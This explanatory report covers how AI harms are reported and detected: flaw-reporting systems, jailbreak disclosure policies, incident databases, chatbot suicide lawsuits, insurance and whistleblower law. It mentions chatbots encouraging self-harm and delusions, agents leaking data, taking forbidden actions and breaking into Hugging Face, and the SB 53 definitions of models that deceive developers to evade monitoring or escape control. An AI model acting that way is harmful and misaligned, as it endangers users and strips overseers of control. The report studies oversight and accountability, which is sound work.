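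Longpre and colleagues proposed three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about all kinds of problems, not only security, and promise not to punish honest researchers. A shared centre would pass each report to every affected developer.

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a working attempt at the standard form and the shared centre. A person answers between six and 30 questions, and the system identifies who should receive the report. It does not accept child abuse material and directs people who have it to the proper authorities. Zhu and colleagues launched the system as a demonstration, with only a few organisations receiving reports directly. *FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper about the system, describes AI flaw reporting as decades behind software flaw reporting. It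 leaves the question of whether the system increases reporting to later research.

Outside researchers need a safe harbour of this kind because testing a model for harmful answers often breaks its terms of service. An earlier study described by Stanford HAI, a university research institute, found that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside researchers. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reporting programmes for other businesses, published a standard safe harbour for its customers to adopt. Those that do promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some restrictive terms, and to support a researcher if someone else makes a claim. But the promise covers only systems that the customer owns or controls, so a researcher who wants to check whether a flaw affects a second developer's model needs that developer's promise too.

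### Where users can send a report

OpenAI (2026) opened a programme in March that pays for reports of safety and abuse problems even when they are not security vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers problems such as agents that leak data or take forbidden actions on a large scale. By then, OpenAI's older programme had rewarded reports of 409 security vulnerabilities in about three years.

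Jailbreaks are harder to report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered specific routes for reporting them. For jailbreaks that help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even problems it had already fixed. A researcher who signed might be unable to warn a government, or another developer whose model had the same weakness.

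Both authors do this kind of testing, so they would benefit from better terms, but one of their examples is hard to excuse. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google relied on feedback buttons in its products, with no acknowledgement and no space to explain the method.

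Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking is a better example to follow. Anyone can report to it without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other developers and publish at an agreed time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it under pressure from the US government rather than because hacking is the greater risk. They want all confidentiality agreements to allow reports to governments and to other affected companies.

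Most users who have a problem to report have received a bad answer rather than found a jailbreak. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires the developers who signed it to tell deployers and users how to report incidents, according to METR. California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency services office to accept reports from the public as well as from developers, but only about critical safety incidents. Someone whose chatbot recommended the wrong dose of a drug would still have few ways to report it besides a thumbs-down button.

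### What public incident databases contain

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents from news stories and volunteers. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, nearly all of them press articles. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically. A third database, AIAAIC, also covers controversies involving AI.

The entries cluster around a few countries and famous companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 424 incidents from the United States in AIAAIC (47% of the total) and 53 from China (6%). In the AI Incident Database, the most frequent deployers were Tesla (39 incidents), Facebook (36) and Google (28). The count alone doesn't show whether Tesla led because its cars are dangerous, because there are many of them, or because journalists like to write about the company.

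An incident enters the database only if someone notices it, a journalist finds it interesting enough to report, and a volunteer submits the article. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press, almost all from English-language reports. A single person often supplies most of the articles about an incident. One such contributor described stopping when new articles added nothing or when time ran out.

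Changes in the total number of reports are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite biases. Public interest in AI produces more reports, but journalists may stop covering routine failures as AI becomes ordinary. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, also warns that databases miss incidents the media don't cover and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

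Mengesha and colleagues show how poorly a database can measure the underlying problem. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations with Americans seeking support. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's monitor had 77 for 2025, but only 3 separate cases were left after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

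Mengesha and colleagues then made their own estimate. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied this share by the number of Americans using any chatbot each week, which they put at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They also used OpenAI's figures on how often successive models gave a bad response.

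| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The database count rose sixfold, the estimated number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, and the rate of bad responses fell by almost half. Each conversation had probably become safer, but someone who relied on the database would think chatbots had become much more dangerous.

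The estimates are rough. They assume that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT, although some companion chatbots popular with teenagers may be worse. OpenAI also measured its models on particularly challenging conversations, so the totals for bad responses could be much too high. Mengesha and colleagues assign only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell. Even if the true number for 2025 were a hundred times smaller than estimated, it would be 40,000, while the database had 12 entries.

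Databases can still show that a type of harm exists and how it happens, but they are nearly useless for measuring how common it is. For harms that are very common or very private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies.

### What lawsuits over chatbots have revealed

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August.

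The Raines found their son's long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. Their complaint quotes many of them and alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nobody intervened. A record like this shows how a chatbot's replies changed over months, which a news story or a survey can't do. It also confirms that AI was involved, but not whether it caused his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

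A victim who never used the chatbot has far less evidence. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in December, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. The family had seen only the conversations he had posted online, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the rest. According to Hochberg's *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), Hugging Face was an exceptional victim because it had its own records, and OpenAI recognised the agents as its own only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

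Internal documents usually come out later than chat logs, through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. Two years later, in January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages from the case, which showed that Meta's staff had warned that its companion chatbots could have sexual conversations with minors. A family that sues has less money and staff than a state attorney general.

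A lawsuit can also end before the public learns much, as Garcia's case shows. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. Nearly two years after her son's death, no court had decided whether the product was defective. The Raines' lawsuit, and seven others that users and families filed against OpenAI in November 2025, had not reached a verdict by early 2026.

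While these cases were pending, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but federal regulators and senators were also pressuring the companies.

Suing is also an unpleasant way to report a problem. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's lawyers asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial. Few families will accept that, and few lawyers will take a case unless the possible damages are large. Lawsuits can therefore work for reporting deaths, but rarely for smaller harms such as a wrongly refused loan.

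A faster route would be to give an official access to the logs after a death, whether or not anyone sues. In Britain, a coroner investigating a child's death can already ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to obtain information about the child's activity from the online services it regulates. A similar power over chatbots would bring out the same evidence in weeks, even when the family can't unlock the phone.

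### Do complaints predict later enforcement?

Complaints cost much less than lawsuits, but an agency needs to know whether they point to real problems. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Patient Complaints and Malpractice Risk* (Hickson and colleagues, 2002) found that, among 645 doctors in an American medical group, those with more complaints were more likely to be sued, even after adjusting for how much clinical work they did. Given one doctor who had been sued and one who had not, a model using complaints, specialty, workload and sex correctly picked the one who had been sued 81% of the time.

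Complaints about driver-assistance software have also led to official action. In February 2022 the US road safety agency opened an investigation into Tesla cars that braked suddenly for no reason, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. The investigation covered about 416,000 cars, so the agency acted on fewer than one complaint per thousand cars. Drivers could easily notice the fault, and they knew which product they were using.

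Agencies choose some of their targets by reading complaints, so it is hard to say how well complaints predict enforcement in general. A strong match between the two may show only that officials acted on what they read. The medical result is less affected by this problem because patients rather than officials decide whether to sue, although the same angry patient may both complain and sue.

Complaints can also be accurate and achieve nothing. The same road safety agency received more than 260 complaints over 11 years about General Motors cars that switched off while moving, according to a *New York Times* count in 2014. The agency had not opened a formal investigation into the faulty ignition switch when the company began a recall that year. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Drivers had reported stalled engines, but nobody at the agency worked out that the same switch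 also disabled the airbags. People who complain about AI will often describe a symptom accurately without being able to see its cause.

### People who do not complain

Critics argue that complaint systems favour visible harms and people who are confident enough to complain. Evidence from consumer fraud supports them. Anderson, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, estimated in 2021 that only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles disputes. Raval's *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020) compared complaints with lists of victims from fraud cases and found that people in heavily Black and Hispanic areas complained less, relative to how often they had been victims.

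Complaint counts can mislead an agency when some groups complain less often than others. Suppose lending software refuses 4,000 applicants who speak fluent English and 4,000 who do not, and that 200 refusals in the first group (5%) and 400 in the second (10%) are wrong. If 10% of the wrongly refused fluent speakers complain, but only 2% of the others do, the agency receives 20 complaints from the first group and 8 from the second. It would conclude that fluent speakers have the bigger problem, even though twice as many of the other applicants were wrongly refused.

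Random sampling can correct this. If loan officers recheck 500 refusals from each group without seeing the software's score, they should find about 25 errors in the first group and 50 in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. This method works even if applicants don't know that AI was involved or that anything went wrong. The triage hospital could also phone a random sample of patients, with interpreters, to ask how long they waited and what happened afterwards.

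Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters, however. If a system seriously harms one person in 100,000, a sample of 500 has about a 0.5% chance of including a victim. Complaints and lawsuits are much better ways to find such cases, because the victim or the family comes forward. An organisation with a small budget should sample for frequent, hidden errors and keep a complaint line open for rare, obvious ones.

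Outreach can bring in some of the people who would otherwise stay silent. In 2021 the FTC set up a way for legal aid organisations to report fraud on behalf of their clients, who may never have heard of the agency. The same approach would suit AI, since a debt adviser who sees thirty puzzling refusals from one bank is more likely to suspect software than any one of the applicants is. Outreach also raises the number of complaints, so the agency should record which ones came through it. Otherwise, a successful campaign in one city will look like a sudden failure of the software there.

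## What insurers can detect and require

A debt adviser who suspects that a bank's software is unfair can only report it. The bank's liability insurer, which pays when the bank has to compensate someone, can charge the bank more, require changes or refuse to renew the policy. It may also see claims from other clients that use the same software. But insurers collect this information to set prices and settle claims, and rarely share it with anyone who could warn the public.

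### How an insurer learns about a risk

An insurer usually starts with an application form. For a hospital, the form could ask which AI systems it runs, which decisions they affect and who checks their output. The insurer can then verify the answers. In a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's paper *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) describes pollution insurers that send engineers to inspect landfills. An insurer could similarly check a hospital's AI by running it on a sample of the hospital's past cases.

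Inspections are expensive, so insurers often accept clients' answers and check them only after a claim. If they find a serious falsehood, they can refuse to pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this as a cheap way to encourage honesty, since the insurer investigates only the few clients who make claims. But it is a poor way to monitor AI, because the software may already have hurt someone by the time the insurer learns that nobody was checking it.

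The policy can also require the client to keep logs, maintain certain safeguards or report particular events. Many professional liability policies let a client notify the insurer of an event that might lead to a claim, which secures cover if someone sues years later. In the triage example, such a provision would give the hospital a selfish reason to report the burst appendix within weeks.

Claims provide the most detail, because the insurer has to work out what happened and who was at fault. Suppose the insurer of a dozen hospitals holds 60 claims from patients whom the triage software ranked too low. About 5% of patients need an interpreter, so they should account for about 3 of the claims if the software treats everyone alike. But it makes errors three times as often with these patients, so the insurer should expect about 8. Chance alone would produce that many only about 1% of the time,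 so a careful analyst would notice. But if these patients are only a third as likely to sue, the insurer will receive about 3 claims from them, the same number it would expect if the software treated everyone alike.

What an insurer learns also depends on its type. The patient's health insurer pays for his operation whoever was to blame, and such insurers seldom track which products injure their customers. A liability insurer, however, has to find out why someone is suing its client.

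### Moral hazard and the price of monitoring

People with insurance bear less of the cost of an accident, so they have less reason to prevent one. The resulting drop in care is called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the ways insurers respond, including charging careful clients less, leaving clients to pay part of each loss, and refusing claims from clients who break the policy's terms.

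Suppose a bank that uses an AI system has a 2% chance each year of losing $20 million, an expected loss of $400,000. Monitoring costs $100,000 a year and halves that chance, which cuts the expected loss by $200,000, so it is worth buying. But if an insurance policy covers the whole loss at a fixed price, the bank gains nothing from monitoring and will probably skip it.

The insurer can fix this by charging less to clients that monitor their systems. A $150,000 discount leaves the bank and the insurer each $50,000 ahead, but the insurer must make sure that the monitoring happens.

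A deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays, works less well here. With a $1 million deductible, monitoring saves the bank only $10,000 a year (1% of $1 million). The deductible would have to reach $10 million before the bank had enough reason to buy monitoring.

An exclusion is a kind of loss the policy does not cover. The insurer could exclude losses that occur while the monitoring is switched off, which would leave a careless bank facing the full $20 million. It could also exclude all AI losses, which would give the bank good reason to be careful but leave the insurer with no reason to watch the software.

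Policies also limit how much the insurer will pay. If the limit is $5 million, monitoring saves the insurer only $50,000 a year, so the insurer has no reason to fund it. A rich bank would bear the other $15 million itself and save $150,000 a year by monitoring, so it should still pay for it. A start-up with only $4 million to lose would save too little to justify paying.

| Who bears the $20 million loss | Amount | Yearly saving from monitoring |
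|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Start-up | $4 million | $40,000 |
| Victims who receive nothing | $11 million | $110,000 |

Monitoring would save the insurer and the start-up a combined $90,000, which is less than it costs, so they won't buy it even if they cooperate perfectly. Most of the benefit would go to people outside the contract.

### Do insurers make their clients safer?

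Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can regulate conduct, sometimes better than the government does. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, but a government agency may not. Competition also rewards insurers that find cheap ways to prevent accidents, because they can charge less than their rivals. Insurers can offer clients a choice of precautions at different prices, while a regulator often has to impose the same rule on everyone.

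Their examples mostly involve well-understood risks. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars, and they have often given 20% discounts to owners who fit a device for tracing stolen cars. Insurers also developed many fire safety standards that lawmakers later adopted. The best evidence that insurers reduce harm comes from workplace injuries. American employers generally have to insure against these, and insurers base many employers' premiums on their past claims. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that this pricing has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

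Two other legal scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, replied in 2022 that insurers' efforts mostly limit a problem that insurance itself creates. For example, an industry might have 100 accidents a year without insurance, 120 once insurance makes firms careless, and 105 after insurers start inspecting them. The inspections prevent 15 accidents, but the industry still has five more than it would without insurance. Trout describes other failures that critics have documented, such as insurers charging too little to win customers or helping clients avoid liability by hiding information.

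The two sides disagree partly about what to compare. A list of inspections and discounts shows that insurers try to reduce losses, but not that insured firms are safer than they would be if they had to pay for accidents themselves. To show that, researchers would need accident rates with and without insurance. Workplace injuries suit this kind of research because they are frequent and employers record them, but AI harms are much harder to count.

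### The record of cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is the closest precedent for AI insurance. It also covers a new and changing technology, and the US government has repeatedly hoped that insurers would improve their clients' security. Talesh's *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025) examines whether they did. Between 2016 and 2022, Talesh interviewed 70 people in the field, including underwriters, brokers and security experts, and attended eight industry conferences. He also bought access to a database that insurers use, which covers more than 90,000 cyber events.

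Insurers offered clients many services to prevent break-ins, such as staff training and scans for weaknesses. But the people Talesh interviewed said that clients rarely used them, and more than one said that under 10% did. Some clients feared that the insurer would use what it found to reject a later claim. Others thought the services were poor. One security expert said that nobody can provide $120,000 worth of security for a $20,000 premium.

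Insurers could have required these services, but they worried about losing clients to less demanding rivals. Competition was so strong that some insurers removed questions from their application forms. Insurers also rarely checked the answers of small and medium-sized firms until a claim was filed.

Talesh also summarises earlier studies with similar findings. Romanosky and colleagues (2019) examined cyber policies and found that insurers rarely used discounts to encourage better security. Baker and Shortland (2022) interviewed 25 people who knew the markets for cyber and kidnap insurance. They concluded that European kidnap insurers try to contain the crime, whereas American liability insurers focus on reducing what their clients owe.

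Clients did value the help that insurers provided after a break-in. Many called a lawyer from the insurer's list first, partly because legal privilege would keep their communications confidential. That confidentiality is a serious drawback for monitoring. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on more than 60 interviews, found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a report, in case someone suing the client obtains it. An insurer that handled AI incidents this way could leave the public knowing less than before.

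An article from Tech Policy Press, however, credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard. Many insurers began requiring it around 2020 and 2021, when ransomware claims were rising fast. Regulators and software companies were also pushing for it, so it is unclear how much difference the insurers made.

Some of the interviews that Talesh quotes date from 2019 or earlier, before insurers became stricter. His evidence consists largely of what insiders told him, and he did not compare break-in rates at insured and uninsured firms. It therefore supports Abraham and Schwarcz on how insurers behave when competing for customers, but it doesn't show that cyber insurance has no effect on security. Insurers seem to demand more once they have lost money, and learning about AI that way would be expensive.

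### Exclusions of generative AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI losses they had never priced. Insurers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to their experience with hacking about twenty years ago, when they excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cover for them.

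In January 2026, three standard AI exclusions took effect for commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, wrote the exclusions, and insurers can choose whether to use them. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of all three.

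| Form | Claims arising out of generative AI that the insurer no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The large insurers W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use these forms or their own equivalents by April, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). These records are state filings, not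 policies, so a single national insurer could account for dozens of them, and the count does not show how many businesses have lost cover.

The scope of the exclusions is also unclear. Lyons reports that the broadest form defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text or images. A language model that reads nurses' notes and explains its rankings would probably meet that definition, but a model that only produces a credit score might not. The phrase "arising out of" is broad as well, so a builder who used AI for one cost estimate might lose cover for a later claim involving that estimate, even if people did the rest of the work.

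The triage hospital would rely mainly on professional liability insurance, which these three forms do not change. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies too. Other insurers still do not make clear whether they cover AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard, where vague wording could lead to disputes over claims.

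Insurance exclusions for harm caused by AI could make AI incidents harder to detect. A hospital that writes "software error" in a patient's file may give its insurer grounds to refuse the claim, so its managers have a reason to blame staffing instead. The insurer saves money by proving that AI was involved, so it may get better at tracing harm to AI. But it would do so to refuse claims, and it wouldn't have to pay for the next AI incident either.

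### Policies written for AI

Some specialist insurers sell the cover that others are removing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 such products and extensions, drawn from insurers' public materials. These are four of the clearest examples.

| Product | What the insurer covers | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | A guarantee to customers that an AI system will perform as promised | Sold since 2018, with regular reports on performance |
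| Armilla's AI liability policy | Errors by AI models and failures of AI agents | Launched in April 2025, with a $25 million limit since January 2026 |
| AIUC's AI liability policy | Invented answers, data leaks and similar failures of AI agents | Limit of $50 million, tied to an audit against the AIUC-1 standard |
| HSB's AI liability policy | AI liability of small businesses | Launched in March 2026 |

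Two of these products could help with monitoring. Leung and colleagues suggest that regular reports could let Munich Re spot a cluster of failures early. AIUC ties its insurance to an audit, which gives developers a financial reason to let someone check their agents even without a law requiring it. But AIUC also promotes the standard and sells the policies, so it earns more when more companies pass. An AIUC employee writing for the Institute for Law & AI leaves open whether such checks will become a box-ticking exercise.

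Public materials also don't reliably show what an insurer will pay. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 products, older policies and exclusions. In 53% of the 461 combinations where an insurer's position was visible, the threat appeared to be covered. They call this an upper bound because a web page can mention a risk without the contract covering it, and they did not examine the contracts.

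The risks insurers offer to cover bear little relation to what has gone wrong so far. A companion study matched the same threats to 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a system gets worse as conditions change, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered fraud with faked voices or videos, the most frequent recent problem. Gaps in the incident data may explain part of the mismatch, since the triage software's slow failure with one group of patients would probably never reach the news.

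There is no direct evidence yet that AI insurance lowers harm. None of these insurers publishes detailed data on its losses, and by mid-2026 Armilla and AIUC had been selling policies for less than two years. The case for AI insurance depends on theory and insurance's mixed record in other fields. Customers can reasonably value an audit for what it finds, but they shouldn't assume that an insured system is safer.

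### Making insurers report claims

Law can force insurers to disclose what they know. In 1986 the US Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank, partly to stop incompetent doctors from hiding their records by moving to another state. An insurer that pays a malpractice claim against a doctor or other health practitioner must report it within 30 days, however small the payment. The report names the practitioner, gives the amount and describes what allegedly went wrong. An insurer can be fined for each payment it fails to report. Hospitals must check the data bank when they take on a doctor and every two years afterwards. The public cannot look up individual doctors, but researchers can use a version without names.

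The data bank has a well-known gap. Reports concern individual practitioners, so if a patient drops the doctor from the claim and only the hospital pays, nobody has to report the payment. Reporting can also affect whether people settle claims. Waters and colleagues found in 2003 that doctors and their insurers had become less likely to settle since the data bank opened, especially for payments under $50,000.

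A register of AI claims could avoid both problems by recording the system rather than the person and by including claims that close without payment, so that refusing to settle would not keep a case out. Florida already requires insurers to report medical malpractice claims that close without payment.

| What the register would record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Developer, system and version | Connects claims from different deployers |
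| What the system produced, and what people did with it | Separates software errors from mistakes in use |
| Type and severity of harm, and any relevant patient or customer group | Reveals errors that affect one group more than others |
| Dates of the event and the claim | Shows how late the warning comes |
| Amount paid, or the reason for paying nothing | Includes claims that the insurer refused under an AI exclusion |
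| How many clients use the system, and how much | Makes it possible to calculate a rate |

Large companies often pay claims themselves, and some developers promise to cover certain customer losses, so the duty to report would have to include both groups. Confidential settlements would need an exception for reports to the register. As with medical device reports, the law could stop people from using a report as evidence of fault. A public body could then warn every deployer of a system without naming the victims or the hospital that settled.

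In the 1980s American anaesthetists began to study insurers' files on closed malpractice claims, and found a pattern that no single hospital would have seen enough injuries to notice. *Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (Caplan et al., 1990) examined 1,541 claims and found that 522 (34%) involved breathing problems. Reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented the injury in 72% of those cases. These findings strengthened the case for devices that measure oxygen and carbon dioxide, which became standard in operating rooms.

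Some cyber insurance professionals have been open to pooling their data. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) reports on a focus group of underwriters, claims specialists and others, who discussed a shared dataset for the industry. Insurers may still object that claims data give them an advantage over their rivals, though newcomers have little data to protect. For AI, Leung and colleagues suggest that regulators collect claims data from insurers. A single request would be an easy way to find out whether there are enough claims to justify a permanent register.

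### Too few claims, or too many at once

Insurers may need a long time to learn which precautions work. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients without monitoring, each with a 2% yearly chance of a loss, and 1,000 with monitoring, whose chance is 1%. After a year it should have about 20 claims from the first group and 10 from the second. If monitoring made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still appear about one time in ten, so the insurer couldn't be confident that monitoring helps. AI insurers have far fewer comparable clients, and the systems they insure may change several times before insurers have enough data.

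Losses that hit many clients at once are a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance per year of a $5 million claim. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer should expect about 10 a year, costing $50 million. Years with more than 20 claims should come less than once every 500 years. Now suppose all the hospitals use the same model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing at all of them at once. The average yearly cost is still $50 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in a bad one.

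Leung and colleagues consider this the one truly new problem that AI poses for insurers, because so many businesses rely on models from a few developers. They found no product that covers it. An insurer could limit how many clients it accepts that use the same model, which would at least require it to record which model each client uses. That record would help a regulator find everyone affected by a fault.

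The damages from the largest disasters would exceed the limit of any insurance policy. An essay in the magazine *Noema* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer long before it had paid them all, so the prospect of even greater harm would give it no further reason to take care. A $50 million insurance policy would hardly change that.

### Should insurance be compulsory?

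A law could require developers or deployers to buy insurance, as most US states do for drivers and employers. This would help people harmed by firms that can't afford to compensate them. It would also stop firms from going without cover to avoid an insurer's questions. But experience with cyber insurance suggests that firms would look for the insurer that asked the fewest questions, so the law would have to set minimum checks as well as a minimum amount of cover. It would also work only if someone was willing to sell the policies.

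Trout argues for a narrow mandate instead. A few leading developers would have to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its clients own. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. Because there would be only one insurer, it would not need to lower its standards to win customers, and each developer would have a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Trout accepts that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the government intervenes. He works for AIUC, which could benefit from more demand for AI insurance, although he reports that the company did not fund the research.

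Nuclear power shows that something similar can work. Each large American reactor must have about $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all reactor operators must contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion, so each has a reason to worry about a badly run plant elsewhere. But nuclear operators already had licences and government inspectors, so we can't tell from their safety record what insurance would achieve alone. A single AI insurer could also become too close to the handful of developers that owned it.

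Compulsory insurance also depends on liability. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that owes its victims nothing has little to insure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, does not focus on making developers liable for the harm their systems cause.

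Some disasters would cost more than any company could pay, so the *Noema* essay recommends punitive damages, which courts add on top of compensation to punish a defendant. A court could impose them after a smaller accident that might easily have become a catastrophe, while the developer still had money to lose. This would make near misses expensive and give insurers a reason to look for them. But the court would have to learn how close the accident came to disaster, and often only people inside the company would know.

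## Which whistleblowers the law protects

Someone inside an AI company may know how close an accident came to disaster, but she could be fired for reporting it. Laws against retaliation lower that risk for some people. Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report lawbreaking. This leaves a large gap for AI, because a company can often legally release a model that failed its own safety tests.

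### Five questions that decide a case

1. Who is reporting? Laws usually cover employees, and less often contractors or outside experts.
2. What is the report about? Some laws cover only violations, while others also cover dangers that break no law.
3. Who receives it? Managers and government agencies usually qualify, but journalists rarely do.
4. What does the person believe? She normally needs reasonable grounds for her concern, but she doesn't have to turn out to be right.
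5. What can she get if her employer retaliates? She may get her job back, lost pay, damages or legal costs.

Whistleblowers can lose protection by failing a single legal condition, such as who receives the report. A safety researcher with a well-founded warning may be protected if she sends it to a state's attorney general but not if she sends the same pages to a newspaper.

### California's two levels of protection

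California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, added further protection for some staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models.

| | Section 1102.5 | Added by SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any employee | "Covered employees" of a frontier developer |
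| About what | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53's safety rules |
| To whom | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with such authority |
| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable cause to believe it |
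| Remedy | A lawsuit for damages and legal costs, plus a court order that can protect the employee while the case continues | The same |

SB 53 helps employees at the first level too, because it created new violations for them to report. A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its published safety framework, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Any employee, including a receptionist, can report these violations under section 1102.5.

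Only covered employees can safely report a catastrophic risk when there is no violation. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that nobody yet knows how many people this covers. A broad reading would include everyone who works on information security, because stolen model files can lead to a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then employees near the boundary can't be sure they are protected.

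A covered employee who sues has a fairly favourable burden of proof. She must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

SB 53's extra protection doesn't cover the triage engineer from the earlier example, because her employer makes hospital software rather than frontier models. Section 1102.5 would protect her only if she had reason to believe that the company had broken a rule, perhaps by failing to tell the FDA about a serious injury. The table of error rates alone would probably not be enough.

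### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
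- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

Under these thresholds, a flaw that will almost certainly kill 40 people is too small to count, but a 2% chance of an attack that kills 2,000 may count, even though it also means 40 deaths on average. SB 53 gives no minimum probability, so the researcher has to judge for herself whether 2% is "material". LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep people quiet.

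The single-incident rule leaves out harms that build up slowly. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides in different cities over a year, each would probably be a separate incident. The list of three behaviours also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs using the model as a tool, however large. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to qualifying because no person directed the agents, but no report suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. An employee who had warned about those agents would have been protected only if they had reason to fear far worse harm.

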